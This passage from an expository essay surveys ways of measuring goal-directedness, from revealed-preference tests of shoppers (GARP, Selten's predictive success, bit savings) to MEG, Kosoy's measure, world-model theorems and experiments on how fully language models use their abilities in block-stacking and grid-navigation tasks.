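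The requirement that more is better excludes the constant utility function. The function must also stay the same from day to day, because otherwise the third shopper might want apples on Mondays and bananas on Tuesdays.

An unrecorded good can have the same effect as a hidden change in taste. Suppose the third shopper also bought half a kilo of cherries on Tuesday but none on Monday, when they cost €8 a kilo. Tuesday's full basket would then have cost €13 on Monday, more than the shopper spent that day, so the contradiction disappears. Crawford and De Rock report Hal Varian's 1988 result that no set of purchases can fail the test if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing.

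### How often random choices pass

Even with complete records, a test may be too easy to pass. In the fruit example, a shopper fails only if they buy more than 12/7 kg of apples on Monday and more than 12/7 kg of bananas on Tuesday. If every way of spending the €12 is equally likely, each of these purchases has probability 3/7. A random shopper therefore fails with probability 9/49 and passes with probability 40/49, or about 82 per cent.

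In 1962 Gary Becker considered shoppers who choose at random, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars used them to measure the power of a revealed-preference test. Bronars's measure is the probability that random choices from the same budgets violate GARP. Here that probability is 18 per cent. When it is low, passing the test is weak evidence of utility maximisation.

This evidence can be measured in bits, in the same way as Yudkowsky's optimisation power. If the share of possible behaviour that would pass a test is a, knowing that the shopper passed saves log₂(1/a) bits in describing the purchases. The saving is 0.29 bits in the fruit example, 0.07 bits if 95 per cent of possible behaviour would pass, and 4.3 bits if 5 per cent would.

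Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, took up this problem for household spending. When households pass, they wrote, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They used a measure of predictive success by the economist Reinhard Selten,

r − a,

where r is the share of people who pass and a is the share of possible behaviour that would pass. If everyone passes a test that nothing could fail, the score is zero. If everyone passes a test that almost nothing else would pass, it is close to 1.

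In a 2010 working paper, Beatty and Crawford used what they describe as a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers that covers a broad range of goods. They concluded that accounting for how easy the test is to pass can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs. Tests on household data are often easy to pass. For example, if a household's budget grows so much that it could afford everything it could before and more, its choices under those two budgets can't contradict utility maximisation, whatever it buys.

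Selten derived the difference r − a from axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would give other formulas. Description length gives one. If a code takes the pass rate into account, its average saving per person is

r log₂(r/a) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − a)).

Suppose 95 per cent of people pass a test that 66 per cent of random behaviour would pass, while 30 per cent pass a stricter test that only 1 per cent of random behaviour would pass. Both results have a predictive success of 0.29, but the first saves 0.36 bits per person and the second saves 1.12. Passing a test counts for more in bits when random behaviour would almost never pass it.

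### More goods make the test easier

Crawford and Tian prove that the share of random behaviour satisfying GARP approaches 100 per cent as the number of goods grows, provided that the number of occasions stays fixed and relative prices keep varying within limits. Any cycle includes at least one basket that would, on average, have been too expensive at the prices of the previous occasion in the cycle. A shopper choosing at random could have afforded it at those prices only if it happened to contain mainly goods that were relatively cheap then. This rarely happens when there are many goods, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely produces a much larger share of heads than tails.

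Simulations used price variation like that in grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchase occasions, more than 90 per cent of simulated shoppers who choose at random pass the test of utility maximisation once there are nine goods. Even with fifty occasions, 95 per cent pass once there are 20 goods.

Stronger assumptions about the utility function can make the test harder again. One is that goods fall into groups, such as food and clothing, and that preferences within each group don't depend on what the shopper buys outside it. Under weak separability, the values of the groups can combine in any well-behaved way, while under additive separability they simply add up. For 24 goods and ten occasions, Crawford and Tian's figures imply the following savings:

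| Assumption | Random behaviour that passes | Bits saved by passing |
|---|---|---|
| Any well-behaved utility function | 99.96% | 0.0006 |
| Three groups of eight, weakly separable | 73% | 0.45 |
| Three groups of eight, additive | 66% | 0.60 |
| Six groups of four, weakly separable | 7% | 3.8 |
| Six groups of four, additive | 0.5% | 7.6 |

The percentages for weak separability are upper limits, so the true savings may be larger. These savings assume someone chose the groups before seeing the purchases. Otherwise the description must also specify which of about 4.5 trillion ways to divide 24 goods into six groups of four was used, which takes 42 bits.

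Some experiments include much harder tests. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, reports that random choices pass its tests at rates from 43 per cent to about one in ten million. Passing the hardest test saves about 23 bits, or about 20 if the test allows one error and about 17 if it allows two.

### Near misses and flexible models

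GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single inconsistency is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how far the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before the contradictions disappear. For the third shopper, the rejected basket cost €9 on each day, which is 75 per cent of the €12 spent, so the index is 0.75. Consistent choices score 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that some inconsistent choices also score 1. This happens if the shopper could only just afford one of the rejected baskets, because the slightest reduction in the budget then breaks the cycle.

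In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that satisfies GARP. Like an epsilon-greedy planner, the index treats all exceptions equally, whereas the CCEI depends on how much money was at stake. If two of 25 choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, the Houtman–Maks index is 0.92, and specifying which two takes 8.2 bits.

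The comparison with random behaviour can also mislead if it counts only exact fits. A curve that winds all over a square covers none of its area but passes close to every point. Similarly, an economic model with a few adjustable numbers may fit almost no possible data exactly and still come close to nearly all of it. Selten's a would then be almost zero, which would make the model look very demanding even though it is very flexible.

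Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how flexible a model is. They generate random hypothetical data that meet basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and check how closely the model can fit them. A model that fits almost all of these data well is not restrictive, so a good fit to real people's behaviour is not impressive. They apply the method to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, and to a model of how players in a game reason about one another.

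The original measure treats all settings of a model's parameters alike. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds a version that depends on how probable each setting is. If one setting has all the probability, even a model that could fit almost anything makes a single prediction and counts as fully restrictive. A prior over utility functions plays a similar role in the description-length measures.

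### People in experiments and supermarkets

Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often, so their tests can be harder to pass than those using most household data. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such an experiment over the internet. The 2013 working paper describes 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that the computer varied at random. They knew that only one account would pay and that each was equally likely to do so. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid €0.25 a point.

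Consistency varied widely between people. Those with higher incomes or more education scored higher on average, as did younger people. Among people mainly responsible for their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and household structure. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a decision-making ability that matters outside the experiment. The association is substantial but doesn't establish that consistency makes people richer.

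The test used only two accounts, and with two goods every inconsistency includes a direct conflict between two choices. Maurice's circle of home, Rome and the mountains, where the inconsistency appears only when all three choices are considered together, would need at least three goods. But more accounts would weaken the test. Crawford and Tian calculate that with 20 accounts and budgets drawn the same way, 60 per cent of random choosers would pass.

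*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) compares people with random choosers in four domains. It takes each person's CCEI and subtracts the average that random choices from the same budgets would score. The difference was 0.262 for choices about risk, 0.266 for choices between earlier and later payments, 0.247 for sharing money with someone else and 0.244 for food. People were thus clearly more consistent than chance, and by similar amounts in all four domains. (GPT, OpenAI's language model, scored slightly higher, between 0.274 and 0.281.)

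Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also shop consistently. They had two years of supermarket records for 1,055 people in southern China, and gave the same people 22 choices similar to those in the Dutch experiment. Consistency scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, whichever index they used. Another 302 people made choices about risk, sharing and food in an experiment, and their scores were moderately correlated across the three kinds of choice. Supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts.

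This counts against treating consistency as one general ability, but part of the gap may come from how consistency was measured in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues combined each person's monthly purchases into two goods, meat and vegetables, and used the average price per kilo as each good's price. Someone who switches from mince to steak then appears to face a higher price for meat, even if no price has changed. The records also leave out what people bought elsewhere. Supermarket scores were only weakly to moderately correlated across types of food and across years, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure.

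On this evidence, people come fairly close to maximising a stable utility function when they make small, clear choices between two goods in an experiment. The evidence from everyday spending is much weaker, because many of the tests are easy to pass and the records are incomplete. Passing a test also does little to narrow down what a person will choose. If each of the 25 budgets in an experiment offered 64 options, describing all the choices would take 150 bits. Knowing that the person passed a test that 5 per cent of random choosers would pass saves only 4.3 of those bits. A specific utility function could save far more, but many different functions usually fit the same choices.

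In the Dutch experiment, the utility function could be any increasing function of the points in the two accounts, so it needn't be an expected utility. Choi and colleagues mention that a disappointment-averse person can satisfy GARP, although such a person may violate the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The results are therefore compatible with the Allais paradox.

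Random choice is also a weak alternative to compare with utility maximisation. A shopper who always spends half the money on apples and half on bananas passes every possible test, because these purchases maximise the quantity of apples multiplied by the quantity of bananas. But "spend half on each" describes the shopper's choices completely without mentioning a goal. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem, in which case the preferences their choices reveal may not be their real ones.

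None of these choices requires much planning either. In the Dutch experiment, participants could see every available combination of points on the screen, and one choice didn't affect which options came next. The walker in the maze has to work out where a series of moves will lead, and a person could make all 25 choices consistently without being able to do that.

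## Hard cases and the dependence on the observer

A shopper's purchases and a walker's moves are clearly choices, and so far the difficulty has been how to score them. With other systems, people disagree about whether there is a goal or even a choice. The table below applies three measures to seven cases. The measures are Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals with devices, MacDermott and colleagues' MEG, and Kosoy's measure. "Stated" marks a verdict that the researchers themselves give, "definition" marks one that follows directly from the measure's definition, and "inferred" marks one that needs further assumptions about the case.

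| System | Goal or device? | MEG | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Device, since Newton's laws predict the path more simply (stated) | Zero, since it has only one option (definition) | About zero, since its policy is very short (definition) |
| Thermostat | Borderline, since rule and goal are about equally short (stated) | Up to 1 bit a decision (inferred) | About zero, since its rule is short (inferred) |
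| Go network without search | Agent, since the goal is far shorter than the weights (stated) | High against a strong opponent (inferred) | Low, unless computing time counts (inferred) |
| Complete lookup table copied from an expert | Same as the expert (definition) | Same as the expert (definition) | Same as the expert (definition) |
| Uniformly random moves | Device, with probability 0.92 after 100 steps (stated) | Zero (definition) | About zero on average (conjectured) |
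| Assistant that mostly waits for instructions | Depends on which goals are on the list (inferred) | 2 or 200 bits in the example below (inferred) | Low, unless the instructions are hard to carry out (inferred) |
| Perfect minimiser of U | Clearly an agent only if the list includes −U (inferred) | The maximum, if no other policy does as badly (definition) | At most zero for U, but possibly high for −U (definition) |

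MEG gives the stone a score of zero because the stone has nothing to choose, but an observer has to decide that it has no choices. MacDermott and colleagues first pick a candidate decision variable. If an observer lists up, down, left and right as the stone's options at each step, the goal "be as low as possible" saves 2 bits per step. Orseau and colleagues likewise assume someone has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs.

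The thermostat scores well on MEG because MEG compares predictions based on the goal only with a coin toss. If exactly one of "on" and "off" helps at each decision, predicting from the goal saves one full bit each time.

The Go network looks like an agent if the only alternative to describing it by a goal is listing its weights. But a program that searches every possible continuation is much shorter and plays at least as well, so the network scores low on the unbounded version of Kosoy's measure. Counting computing time raises the limit on its score. If a game has 250 choices at each of 150 turns, a full search adds about 1,200 bits to the program's complexity, since the measure takes the logarithm of time. Leaving aside memory, the network can't score much higher than that, however many weights it has. The network's MEG depends on its opponent, because beating someone who loses to almost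 any moves is poor evidence of a goal.

A minimiser can score lower on MEG than a maximiser. The walker that always took one of the 35 routes, out of 16,384, that end at its goal scored 8.9 bits. A walker that never ends there would score only 0.003 bits, because the other 16,349 routes end elsewhere.

Suppose the assistant can wait or move one of three objects at each step, and gets one instruction in a hundred steps. It carries out the instruction and otherwise waits. If the utility function only gives a point for carrying out instructions, waiting is no better than moving objects unasked, and MEG is 2 bits for the whole run. If the function also subtracts points for moving objects unasked, waiting is the only best action at the other 99 steps, and MEG is 200 bits. When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the higher figure. But an observer who assumed a machine had the same four options would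 give it 198 of those bits even if its power was off.

### Does the score belong to the system?

The same stone can score zero or 2 bits a step, and the same assistant can score 2 or 200. Rajcic and Søgaard argue from problems like these that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and the model includes somebody's choice of what counts as an agent, a goal and an environment.

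One of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just the protein in it. It might or might not still run if it could only eat the cheese later. Formally, one goal requires n propositions to be true, and another requires those n plus one more. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two goals a system has without precise definitions of both, which they think are impractical outside toy examples.

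Description length can partly settle which goal to attribute to an agent. Suppose a tennis player wants either to win or to win within an hour. Stating the time limit takes extra bits, so it belongs in the description only if it saves more bits than that in predicting the play. If the player starts taking risks after fifty minutes, it probably does. If nothing in the recorded matches depends on the clock, the goal without the time limit gives the shorter description, though the player may still care about time.

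Their next argument concerns other agents. Two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If they compete, one mouse's best response to the other's detour depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so it depends on what each expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods for solving such games take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer can avoid the problem by fixing one mouse's policy and treating it as part of the other's environment, as with an opponent at Go, but the resulting score applies only against that policy.

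Rajcic and Søgaard also think that Dennett's theory supports their view. If successful prediction is what justifies ascribing a goal, several ascriptions can be equally valid in different contexts, and there is no single underlying goal for a measure to track.

Dennett agreed that more than one description can be acceptable, as with Jones and Brown and their bets on the next dot, but he didn't conclude that the patterns were unreal. Someone may have to look at a picture in a certain way to notice its black and white bars, yet the shorter message for sending it exists whether or not anyone notices them. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the rival, the target variables and the environment, the observer doesn't get to decide whether a goal saves 10 bits or 10,000. The saving can therefore be objective even though it is relative to those choices.

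Rajcic and Søgaard are close to this position. They don't call the measures misguided, and they accept them as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. The practical question is then how much a verdict can change when the assumptions change.

Two of the dependencies are only constants. An observer who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a system being an agent needs about 10 more bits of saving to be persuaded. The coding language is the other: if translators between two languages take 1,000 bits in each direction, the difference between two descriptions changes by at most 2,000 bits. In the maze of 100 by 100 cells, where the goal saves 19,487 bits compared with the table of arrows, this doesn't affect the verdict. On the ten-by-ten grid it easily could. (This assumes that nobody designed either language for the case.)

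The other dependencies can reverse a verdict no matter how much behaviour there is. The verdict on the walker that always goes up depends on whether the rival is a table or a short rule, and the two verdicts move further apart as the grid grows. Changing the target variables can take the MEG of a mouse that always finds the cheese from the highest possible value to zero.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the role of the environment with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat switches on more cooling and makes the room colder still. In the original room, the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" and the rule "if it is too cold, switch on" predicted the same behaviour. After the rewiring, only the rule still predicts what the thermostat does. Testing a system in several environments can therefore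 settle a case that was a tie in one of them.

### The lookup table and the view from inside

Suppose someone asks a Go expert for a move in every possible position and stores the answers in a table. The table would be impossibly large, but it would play exactly as the expert does, so all three measures give the table and the expert the same score. On Dennett's view this is correct, because a good way to predict the table's next move is to ask which move would win.

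Many people would say that the goal belongs to the expert and that the table has none. The table doesn't look ahead, and nothing in it represents winning. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) takes this side and proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one.

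More games under the same rules can't settle this disagreement. As with Shah's two programs for noughts and crosses, the difference appears only when someone changes the rules, and even then a table could have entries for the new rules.

Tables that cover every change quickly become impossible to build. The ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁸⁰ possible patterns of walls, so storing a 200-bit table for each takes about 3 × 10⁵⁶ bits, compared with the 500 bits assumed earlier for a planner. If a machine of ordinary size finds its way through whatever walls one puts up, it can't be storing an answer for every case. Behaviour in enough different environments is therefore evidence about mechanism, although it doesn't show which one the machine uses.

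Examining a system's internals also raises difficulties. The Go network fails a test for explicit search despite playing at a high level. Testing for a represented goal requires deciding what counts as representing one, and Rajcic and Søgaard raise two problems with this. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in completely different ways. Second, a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. They also cite a study of mice in which neurons tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

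Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to predict a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

This is weak evidence, partly because sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal. The weights must also contain the information the classifier failed to find, because anyone can run a network on a few points and see which task it learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifier's limitations may explain the result, but they doubt it because both a linear and a non-linear classifier failed.

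### What competence shows about a system's model of the world

Some mathematical results let us infer from a system's behaviour what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. This model consists of estimates of the probability of reaching each next state from each state and action.

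The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state can lead to every other, and that the agent sees the state fully. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every goal of that length. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

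√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and goals of up to 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent is optimal. If the agent reaches only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.1. So agents that often fail must still have learned a good deal if they can handle long goals.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's attempts to open a door succeed. We can ask the robot to bring about either "at most k successes in n attempts" or "more than k successes", and to show by its first action which one it is aiming for. A competent robot picks the more likely option, so the value of k at which its choice changes, divided by n, is close to the probability of success.

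Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are.

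"Contain" has a weak sense here, because the algorithm uses only the policy. A lookup table with a good move for every goal and history would contain a world model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan, so it can't be used to decide between the two views of the table. The agents in the theorem also get their goals from outside, like the assistant that waits for instructions, so the theorem doesn't show that a competent system has a goal of its own.

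Levine describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in how their environment works. In his example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works better. Treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients with the factor and 20 per cent of those without it, while treatment B cures 60 per cent of both groups. If an experimenter varies the share of patients with the factor and tells the agent the share each time, a well-informed agent switches from B to A when the share reaches about 57 per cent. The switching point gives one equation about the cure rates, and further experiments give more.

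These theorems recover the model from behaviour and a known goal, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a known model to recover the goal. Behaviour alone can't determine both, as in the example of Alice's hand of poker.

### Measurements on language models

Among the tests on language models, Xu and Rivera's LLaMA classifier came closest to the measures in the table, but it may have detected noise in the training. Later work has mostly measured something else. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* asks how far a model uses the abilities it has. Its score is

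(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

The tests involved stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from the blocks available, and it could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm given how well it measures, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

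To estimate those abilities, the researchers tested each part of a task separately, then simulated how well a model would do on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had in the separate tests. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant text added. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

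Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

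The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. But the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity very well. The score also depends on dividing the task into the right parts, because a model that can measure and stack but can't combine the two will score low even if it is trying to do the task.

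This isn't a description-length measure. It counts centimetres of tower and not bits of behaviour, and it has no penalty for complicated goals.

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids written out as text. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

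Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. It identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within a cell or two of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, since several moves can be right on an inaccurate map.

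Their results are also not in bits, but one can convert some of them. In the grids without loops, exactly one move is best in each cell, and the model chose it 66.6 per cent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other three moves, knowing the goal and the true map saves about 0.55 of the 2 bits per move. With the reconstructed maps, agreement was 65.8 per cent, which saves at most about 0.53 bits. So the reconstructed maps don't yet give a shorter description of the behaviour than the true ones. Accepting any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal raises agreement, but also lets more moves count as correct.

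The activations also contained some information about later moves. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about its route, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent using activations from before the reasoning and 25 per cent for guessing. The decoder was best at predicting all five of the next moves when it used activations from before the reasoning, but it was right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

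None of this establishes that the model acts on the maps. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the maps had been read off, had no effect.
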